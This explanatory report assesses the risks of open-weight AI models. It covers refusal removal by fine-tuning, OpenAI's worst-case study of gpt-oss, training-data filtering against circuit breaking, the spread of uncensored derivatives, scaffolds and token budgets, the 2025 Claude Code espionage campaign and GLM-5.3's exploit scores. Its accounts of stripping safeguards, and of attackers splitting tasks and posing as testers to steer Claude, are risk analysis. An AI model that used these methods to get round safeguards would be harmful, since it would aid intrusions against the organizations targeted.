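### Refusals come off cheaply

In 2023, researchers overrode many of the safeguards in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 by fine-tuning them on ten examples. This cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service, according to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes other early experiments in which fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral refused about 1% of unsafe instructions, compared with 100% before fine-tuning.

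Researchers have since found that even harmless training data can weaken safeguards, so a company that customizes a model for its own business may accidentally weaken them. Removing refusals has also become easier. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that this used to require some knowledge of a model's internals, but a free tool released in late 2025 does it with a single command. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, people published about 89 new models a month with their refusals removed in the 22 months before the tool came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

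In a 2025 survey that 10a Labs cites, these modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Someone who gets a refusal from one version can try another, so a developer of open weights should plan for a model that never refuses.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes. Before the release, the company's researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

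OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on such tests. For hacking, they trained it in a coding environment on 264 practice challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or file to find a hidden piece of text.

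The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", a danger level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology by giving novices meaningful help. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

On the four main biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests another already matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

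Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals. On a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it passed the experts' score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement to the loss of refusals and to the browser. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even when trained specifically for that task, so there is little sign that the training added much new ability.

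The hacking experiment better isolates the ability added by fine-tuning, because gpt-oss never refused those tasks and seldom found anything useful on the web. The extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or abandoning promising approaches, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge, and practice on hacking challenges did not correct these problems.

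Repeated attempts could partly make up for this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that with 367 attempts at each challenge, the model would solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group could make that many attempts when looking for flaws in a copy of some software on its own machines. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would be much more likely to attract attention.

The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The researchers also warned that a series of releases, each adding little, could eventually raise open-weight models above the High level.

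The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers fine-tuned their own model but not the others. This error is on the cautious side when judging whether the release increased risk.

### What the gpt-oss result still depends on

Wallace and colleagues studied close to a worst case for attacker skill. They assumed an attacker far more capable than the novices in most uplift trials, one who has technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and can collect specialist data, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's own training methods, which few outsiders could match in 2025.

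The assumption about data is weaker. The researchers describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete. The hacking set, for example, included no real cases of previously unknown software flaws. An intelligence agency or a biotechnology company might have much better data. The researchers also kept their scaffolds simple and did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They acknowledge that better scaffolds or the missing documents might each have brought further gains.

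METR (2025), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before release under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reports adopting nine. METR found that OpenAI had fully addressed five of the six most urgent ones and partly addressed the other, a request for clear criteria for deciding whether a model had reached the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them. Readers can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests but can't check how far either model was from the threshold.

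A footnote in METR's review raises a larger problem. A biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result. An attacker with no money or expertise could then download a model that took both to make. METR says that OpenAI's threat model excluded this case. The study therefore covers a skilled attacker working alone, but not this more ordinary possibility.

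In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had evaluated was well below the High level for hacking. Since then, hosted models have become able to find serious flaws in widely used software, and open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 have also advanced. The weights of gpt-oss have not changed, but someone fine-tuning it today has better methods and can train it on the answers of much stronger hosted models. So although the study is good evidence about the 2025 release, it is much weaker evidence about what someone could make of those weights now.

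### The same question for Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026, almost a year later. A fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do included versions trained to comply with harmful requests, and these gave no new uplift. The company also ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organizations early access.

OpenAI's study is more informative than Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Wallace and colleagues state the attacker's budget, name the comparison models and report scores before and after training. The card gives no figures for the versions without refusals. It also doesn't mention training Inkling on specialist material to make it better at a dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Testing a version that merely complies measures only C in the formula above.

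This omission matters more for Inkling than for most models because Thinking Machines expects people to train it further. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the company presents Inkling as a base for customization, not as the strongest model available.

The company's judgment that Inkling would add little risk is still plausible, because stronger open-weight models already existed. On a test of command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%, so an attacker choosing a model to fine-tune for hacking would have had little reason to prefer Inkling. Hardware is also an obstacle, because Inkling has 975 billion parameters and even a compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. But one person could pay to rent the machines and run a tool that many people use.

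### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If fine-tuning mostly uncovers what a model already knows, a developer could try to keep it from ever learning the dangerous parts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The stricter of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The more elaborate filter, which used a second model to review the flagged documents, took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

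The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, they scored near chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and somewhat better in the ordinary multiple-choice format.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models substantially resisted this. Earlier defenses, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

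The researchers compared filtering with one of the best earlier defenses, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous topic. The two defenses failed in different situations.

| What the attacker does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions directly | Little knowledge | Little knowledge |
| Fine-tunes on unrelated text | Still little knowledge | Knowledge quickly returns |
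| Fine-tunes on related biology text | Substantial resistance | Fails much sooner |
| Puts the missing information in the prompt | Model uses it | Model mostly fails to use it |
| Fine-tunes and also puts the information in the prompt | Model uses it | Model uses it |

A filtered model can therefore still work with dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information doesn't need a model to find it. That is true of facts, but less so of advice on how to apply them. Models trained with both defenses withstood more kinds of attack, but they also failed against fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

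The resistance to fine-tuning is also modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers point out that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create. That cost would stop a hobbyist, but the attacker in OpenAI's study has a budget in the millions. A group that had paid for the data could also share the fine-tuned model, so later users wouldn't have to pay for the data themselves.

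Filtering probably works best for specialized facts that appear in a small share of documents. Other researchers have found that it does not reliably prevent toxic language, which a model can produce without precise knowledge. It would also be hard to apply to hacking, because much of the relevant skill is ordinary programming. Removing only part of the material may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

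It is unclear how well filtering works in much larger models, which may infer missing facts from the remaining data. The models in the experiment were weak even for their size, and the tests were multiple-choice questions. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described filtering as more robust than other methods but considered safeguards for open-weight models immature overall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists tamper resistance as a research goal. In July 2026, Thinking Machines, which would benefit from a solution, called the removal of specialized dangerous knowledge "an active research question".

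### One person's work, thousands of users

When an engineer removes a model's refusals and publishes the modified copy, as in the break-in example, everyone who can find that copy has a model without them. A test of typical users would miss this risk if only one in 10,000 could make the change.

Three studies have counted such copies in different ways, so their totals are not directly comparable, but each found thousands. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of AI in cybercrime, identified 11,598 models without refusals among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number created each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The 2025 survey that 10a Labs cites counted 8,608. 10a Labs itself counted 3,471 original modifications and 8,164 repackaged copies of them from January 2024 to early March 2026.

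The repackaging matters because it makes the models easier to use. At least 1,055 accounts had published original modifications, and only 24% of them also repackaged models. Other accounts compress the files so they run on an ordinary computer, usually with some loss of quality. 10a Labs found no sign that the two groups coordinated. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals. Programmers then build applications on the copies, and 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. At least 110 of them mention the messaging service Telegram, where someone can use a modified model by messaging it, without installing anything.

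Ease of installation seems to drive this growth more than the supply of models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the one-command tool appeared, while a separate service that installs models with a single command was maturing. Of the applications, 43% mention that service in their instructions and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

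Removing an original does little once copies exist. Repackaging is more concentrated than modification, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. 10a Labs therefore suggests that acting against a few repackagers would have more effect. One of the three accounts and its 936 copies have already disappeared from Hugging Face, though 10a Labs says versions persist elsewhere. Stricter hosting rules would probably slow newcomers, but they wouldn't affect files on private machines.

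Most of these derivative models are more compliant than the originals but no more capable. Of the models 10a Labs counted, 41% have between three and eight billion parameters, which makes them small enough for a laptop and far smaller than the leading open-weight models. A novice using one may get franker but worse answers than a hosted model would give. The larger danger is a derivative to which someone has added expertise, as in METR's example of the biology start-up. The counts of modified models don't show how many derivatives of this kind exist.

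### Who benefits, and what downloads leave out

The freedom to modify a model lets people adapt it privately and has large benefits for defenders and researchers. Security teams need models that will analyze malicious software and attack the teams' own systems without refusing. Evaluators need versions that don't refuse so they can measure dangerous abilities, and both OpenAI and Thinking Machines have used such versions. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, open weights make it easier for researchers to find a model's flaws. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how filtering changes the models' internal workings.

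Fine-tuning might favor defenders. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests that researchers study whether training can improve defensive skills while barely improving offensive ones. Skills such as detecting intrusions and securing systems may help defenders more, while evading detection mostly helps attackers. This is still a hypothesis, and attackers could fine-tune an open-weight defensive model for their own purposes.

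Supporters of open release can fairly object that downloads do not measure harm. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model without refusals, or roughly 179 million in total, but one person or automated system can download the same file many times. A few popular models also raise the average, since the tenth most downloaded alone had over 2.5 million. The models averaged only seven "likes".

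Many users also have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, such as writing violent fiction or adult material. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the applications, and it classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Nobody checked the sorting against human judgments, so the 25% is a rough figure. Even an application designed for fraud may have no users. The 1,643 applications averaged only about seven "stars" each, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

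These numbers show that refusal training doesn't stop people from getting a published model to comply. They don't measure how many of those people would have caused harm without the model, or how many tried to cause harm and failed. Low counts would not be very reassuring either, because one download by a capable criminal could matter more than a million by curious hobbyists.

The objection is much weaker for sexual images, where the model's output is itself the harm. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier judgment about sexual images made without consent. Investigators can find these images, and victims can report them. For fraud, hacking and weapons, investigators would have to trace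 an incident to a specific derivative model, and no provider has a record of what a model does on a private computer.

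## What tools and agent software add to a model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but people can also extend what a model can do without changing them. A language model by itself only generates text in response to text. Software called a scaffold carries out some of what the model writes and returns the results. For example, if the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, which the model can use to correct mistakes.

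A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs the scaffold keeps notes or replaces earlier work with a summary. The scaffold can also start again after a failure or divide a job among several copies of the model. All of this takes more computing, which evaluators usually limit with a token budget. A test score therefore measures a model with a particular scaffold and budget.

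*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave an early, rough estimate of how much such additions improve a model. It measured each improvement by how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same result. Most of the techniques surveyed were equivalent to more than five times as much training computing, and adding one usually cost less than 1% of the original training. The estimates are a poor guide to current scaffolds because they come from other researchers' results on models that are now very old, and some of the techniques involved fine-tuning. The cost difference still matters, because many people who could never afford to train a leading model can afford to improve one.

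### Twenty attempts at the same task

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task, and a scaffold lets it start over until it has made 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that every one fails is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A test that allowed one attempt would report 5%, while a patient user would succeed 64% of the time.

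Attempts are rarely independent, though, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose it succeeds half the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine. Its average success rate is still 5% per attempt, but 20 attempts at each task raise the share of tasks it solves to only about 10%.

The user also has to recognize success. If 20 attempts produce 20 plausible answers and nobody can tell which is right, choosing one at random leaves the chance of success at 5%. The user must be able to keep trying after a failure, too. If every failed break-in has a 10% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the intruder out, the chance of getting in within 20 attempts drops from 64% to about 33%.

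*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten short runs that together had the same budget. The ten runs counted as a success if any of them found a right answer. The table gives averages over six models.

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | How the researchers checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | AI grader using doctors' criteria |
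| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 41.7% | 60.6% | AI grader |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 65.7% | 72.0% | Automatic software tests |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | Automatic software tests |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | Code that compares the answer with a reference |

Ten short runs helped most on the medical and expert questions, where a real user would find it hardest to pick out the right answer. They helped much less on the other tests, where a run needs a lot of work before it makes progress. An attacker who could pay for ten full-length runs would get better results than these.

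McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit new answers within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they were not. Hackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether an attack worked, but some flaws give no such signal. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about software that breaks its own implicit rules, which rarely causes the kind of failure that automated tools detect.

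### The same model with a larger budget

AISI has some of the best evidence on token budgets, because it gave the same models more tokens and measured the difference. Its *More compute, more capability* reports models' *80% time horizon* on hacking tasks, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted one recent model's horizon from around 40 minutes to around four hours. For the leading models at the time, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14.

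Ordinary users can afford budgets of this size. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so repeating the gain from a twentyfold increase to 50 million tokens would take another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens per attempt.

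Outside hacking, the results vary. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, raising the token budget from one million to ten million added an average of about 12 points on FrontierMath, though the gain differed greatly between models. On HealthBench, going from 16,000 tokens to ten million added 0.3 points. AISI finds that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The hacking results therefore may not apply to biology, where a model without a laboratory cannot test whether its protocol works.

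Newer models also make better use of large token budgets. AISI estimates that models' hacking ability improved about 60% faster over the previous year with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps an old token limit so that scores stay comparable will therefore underestimate new models by more than old ones.

The budget used in an evaluation partly determines which threat actors it covers. McFadyen and colleagues point out that scores at large budgets indicate what well-funded groups could do, while scores at small budgets indicate what everyone else could do. A developer that reports one score at one budget has assessed the risk from one kind of user, perhaps without intending to.

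### Can better software make up for a weaker model?

Several security researchers argued in 2026 that good agent software lets ordinary models do what companies had presented as the achievement of their most advanced ones. One of them, Niels Provos, used his own open-source framework to build a workflow for finding software flaws. In *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, he describes using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 to reproduce findings credited to frontier models and discover new flaws. He credits the results to the software around the models as well as to the models.

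One of the findings Niels Provos reproduced was a 1998 flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. His *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, published on his own site, explains that he finished the validation by working with Opus 4.6 directly, "with some manual steering", so an expert supplied some of the ability. Reproducing a published discovery is also easier than making it, because the researcher knows there is something to find.

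In *Beyond Fable*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, a small open-weight Qwen model running on a laptop produced about as many findings as frontier cloud models when reviewing a financial app and a voting app. A similar number of findings does not mean they were equally good. SRLabs concludes that local models can almost match cloud models, "but only with the right scaffolding".

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) measured accuracy instead, at finding a type of flaw that lets users open other people's records. It used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 39% with only a prompt, compared with 32% for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Semgrep's purpose-built pipeline scored 53% to 61%. The choice of software seems to have mattered more than the choice between those two models, although Semgrep sells security software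 and has an interest in that result.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives evidence on the other side. It responds to a similar argument by researchers at the security company AISLE, who had rediscovered a flaw using other models, by arguing that this was a textbook flaw, much simpler than the one in OpenBSD. It also describes trials in which several models all failed to identify either of two flaws, and mostly still failed after researchers pointed them to the right function. These trials suggest that software that tells a weak model where to look won't help if the model can't understand the code it finds there.

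Elaborate scaffolds may also be losing some of their value. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the company Winfunc used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six flaws in NGINX, a widely used web server. Winfunc is now removing parts of its scaffold because the models can do much of the reasoning that earlier versions of the scaffold had to spell out. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

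These comparisons are less controlled than AISI's budget tests because they tend to vary the model, the software and the amount of human help together. They suggest that good software can bring a weaker model close to a stronger one on common kinds of flaw, but there is much less evidence that it does so on the hardest ones. If models come to need this software less, the risk could increase, because someone with little skill could then get similar results with a plain prompt.

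### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers who had built a scaffold around its hosted model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

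Human operators chose the targets. Copies of Claude explored the networks, found weaknesses, broke in, collected login details and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. The scaffold tracked progress over several days and handed out the work in pieces, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defenses. Most of the tools were standard open-source software, and the group's own code connected them to the model.

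People approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen login details, and the final choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Some outside security researchers doubted that the AI had worked so independently and objected that Anthropic had published no technical details, such as network addresses, that would let others check the account. The nonprofit MITRE includes the campaign in its public catalogue of attacks, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's description, so it does not independently confirm the account. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, calling the group "a likely China nexus espionage actor".

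The estimate can mislead even if it is accurate. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of activity, which show how much the AI did but not how much each action mattered. Two minutes spent deciding whether to break into a government agency may matter more than an hour of automated scanning.

The attackers also had to spend time checking Claude's output, which sometimes included login details that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

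The case has no baseline to show what AI added, and a well-resourced state group might have broken into the same organizations without it by using more people or more time. Anthropic argues that less experienced groups could now potentially mount similar attacks. That is plausible, but this operation was professionally run, so it can't confirm the claim. The case is better evidence about scaffolds, because the attackers built a hosted model, with its safeguards in place, into a system that could carry out most of an intrusion. Testing Claude's answers to individual requests would probably not have predicted this.

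### An attack is as likely as its hardest step allows

Most attacks need several steps to succeed in sequence, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, as it was for the novices' laboratory tasks. Suppose someone has a 90% chance at three steps of a four-step attack and a 5% chance at the other, which gives the whole attack a 3.6% chance. A tool that makes the three easy steps certain raises this only to 5%, while one that raises the hard step to 80% brings the total to 58%.

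Firefox handles web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off process with little access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that an attacker who knows how to escape the sandbox must first use a separate flaw to take control inside it.

The research organization Epoch AI tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could supply a whole chain (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, since a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, each time producing a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened it. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest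 took 12 of the 48 hours allowed.

In one attempt, GLM-5.3 gained control of memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. It then diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added stages until the attack worked. Against the most recent versions of Firefox, every successful attack also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. A test that checked only whether the model could exploit the first flaw would have recorded a partial success and missed the completed attack.

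The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, even though Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on computing there too. At least one step was still too hard, so success at the others didn't help the attacker. Ament and colleagues warn that a stronger model or better prompts might still succeed.

Epoch AI meant its setup to represent an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but it spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests. The $1,000 figure therefore applies to someone who already has a working setup. A beginner would have to build one or get it from somebody else. As with models whose refusals have been removed, one capable person could do the expensive part and share the result.

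A working attack page is also useless until somebody visits it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, uses the Firefox result to argue that finding an exploit is "only one step in a multi-stage process". This is correct, but the risk also depends on which step the model supplies. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, attackers using known flaws also have to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection, but building the exploit has historically been the step most limited by scarce expertise. A criminal group that already runs convincing fake websites may lack only the exploit. It would gain far more from the model than a novice who can do none of the other steps, and it could sell its services to that novice.

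Evaluators can sometimes see where a model fails in a multi-step attack but not why. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. A better scaffold might well help it keep track but probably wouldn't make up for missing skill. The simulation also has no active defenders, who could stop a real attack.

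### Testing for tools that do not exist yet

Before release, a developer can test a model with the best available scaffolds, at several computing budgets and with repeated attempts. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which more computing no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. Even a score that has stopped rising may rise again with a different scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and treat their results as a lower bound.

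Davidson and colleagues suggest applying protections at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous, to leave a "safety buffer" for improvements that nobody has invented yet. The idea is sound, but the right size for the buffer is hard to know. Increasing the budget twentyfold lengthened one model's time horizon in hacking about sixfold, while an increase of more than 600-fold made almost no difference on medical questions. Using the same buffer for every field would therefore leave some with too little protection and make the rules for others needlessly strict.

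For these reasons, developers should repeat their tests after release, particularly when computing gets cheaper or a much better scaffold appears. They could save work by recording which step stopped the model the first time and retesting that step before repeating the whole attack.

Retesting open-weight models is useful even though the developer can no longer withdraw them, because defenders can act on the results. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Epoch AI ran its browser test that autumn. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27, three days before the results came out.

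## A test case: advanced hacking ability reaches open weights in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model from general release because it was so good at hacking. Around the end of August, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which did almost as well on some of the same tests. The episode is good evidence of how fast a restricted ability can spread, but much weaker evidence of the harm that follows, because nobody can observe what would have happened that autumn without the release.

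### From a restricted release to a free download

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. It gave the model to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing instead of selling it (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026).

The main concern was that models could write exploits, code that uses a flaw in a program to take control or steal data. A flaw is of little use to an attacker without one. The public test ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets toward a working exploit for each. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the final stage, running arbitrary code, for 21 of the 41. Only one other model had reached that stage, for two flaws, using a proprietary scaffold.

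Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16. On August 14 it announced GLM-5.3 but said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting flaws. Only selected security partners had access during the delay, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

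The table shows ExploitBench scores, each of which is the share of possible steps toward an exploit that a model completed. Most come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. CAISI published several of them in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | Who could get it | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organizations | 57.2% | CAISI |
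| GPT-5.5 | Hosted, public | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted, public | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 32% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | 54.4% | Z.ai |

The last figure comes from *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) and is not strictly comparable with the others, because CAISI ran its own version of the test. But Z.ai's claim to have more than doubled its previous model's score has outside support. On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute put GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

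SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on security and coding tests other than bug-finding.

### Two releases from one base model

Z.ai says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, eWeek reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A base model is the result of the first and longest stage of training, before the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to further training, mainly more reinforcement learning in artificial environments. Some of this training was practice at finding security flaws.

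If that is right, anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had most of what it took to make something like GLM-5.3, but lacked Z.ai's training methods, practice environments and computing budget. CAISI's score of 21.4% was accurate for GLM-5.2, but it was less than half the score Z.ai reported two months later for a model built on the same base.

Better testing of GLM-5.2 as it stood might not have revealed this. CAISI did not test versions with the refusal training removed, but the model never refused on ten exploit tasks, so removing refusals would probably have added little. The improvement must have come from hidden ability or new skills, neither of which a developer can fully measure before release. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss tried extra training on hacking, which barely changed the model's scores. Z.ai's result suggests that a small effect from one round of training is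 a poor guide to what longer, better training could do.

The only evidence for the claim about the base model is Z.ai's own statement. Very few groups could have done this work, so a test based on an ordinary criminal could reasonably have left it out. But the group that did the work gave away the result, so the test would have been wrong about what that criminal could download by September. An assessment of open weights therefore needs to consider the best-equipped organization likely to train them further, which may be the original developer.

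### How far open models trailed

In July, between the two GLM releases, AISI published its first measurements of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest suited a person with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

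GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

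The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could make one attempt with Claude or about 70 with DeepSeek's model. If failed attempts had no other consequences, the extra tries could make up for some of the difference in ability.

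AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few simulated networks. It also cautioned against using the lag to predict how soon open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Open models took a little under five months to match Mythos Preview on exploits.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which gives the same four-month lag. When GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described its agentic abilities as rivaling those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but CAISI scored it well below both on exploits. In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

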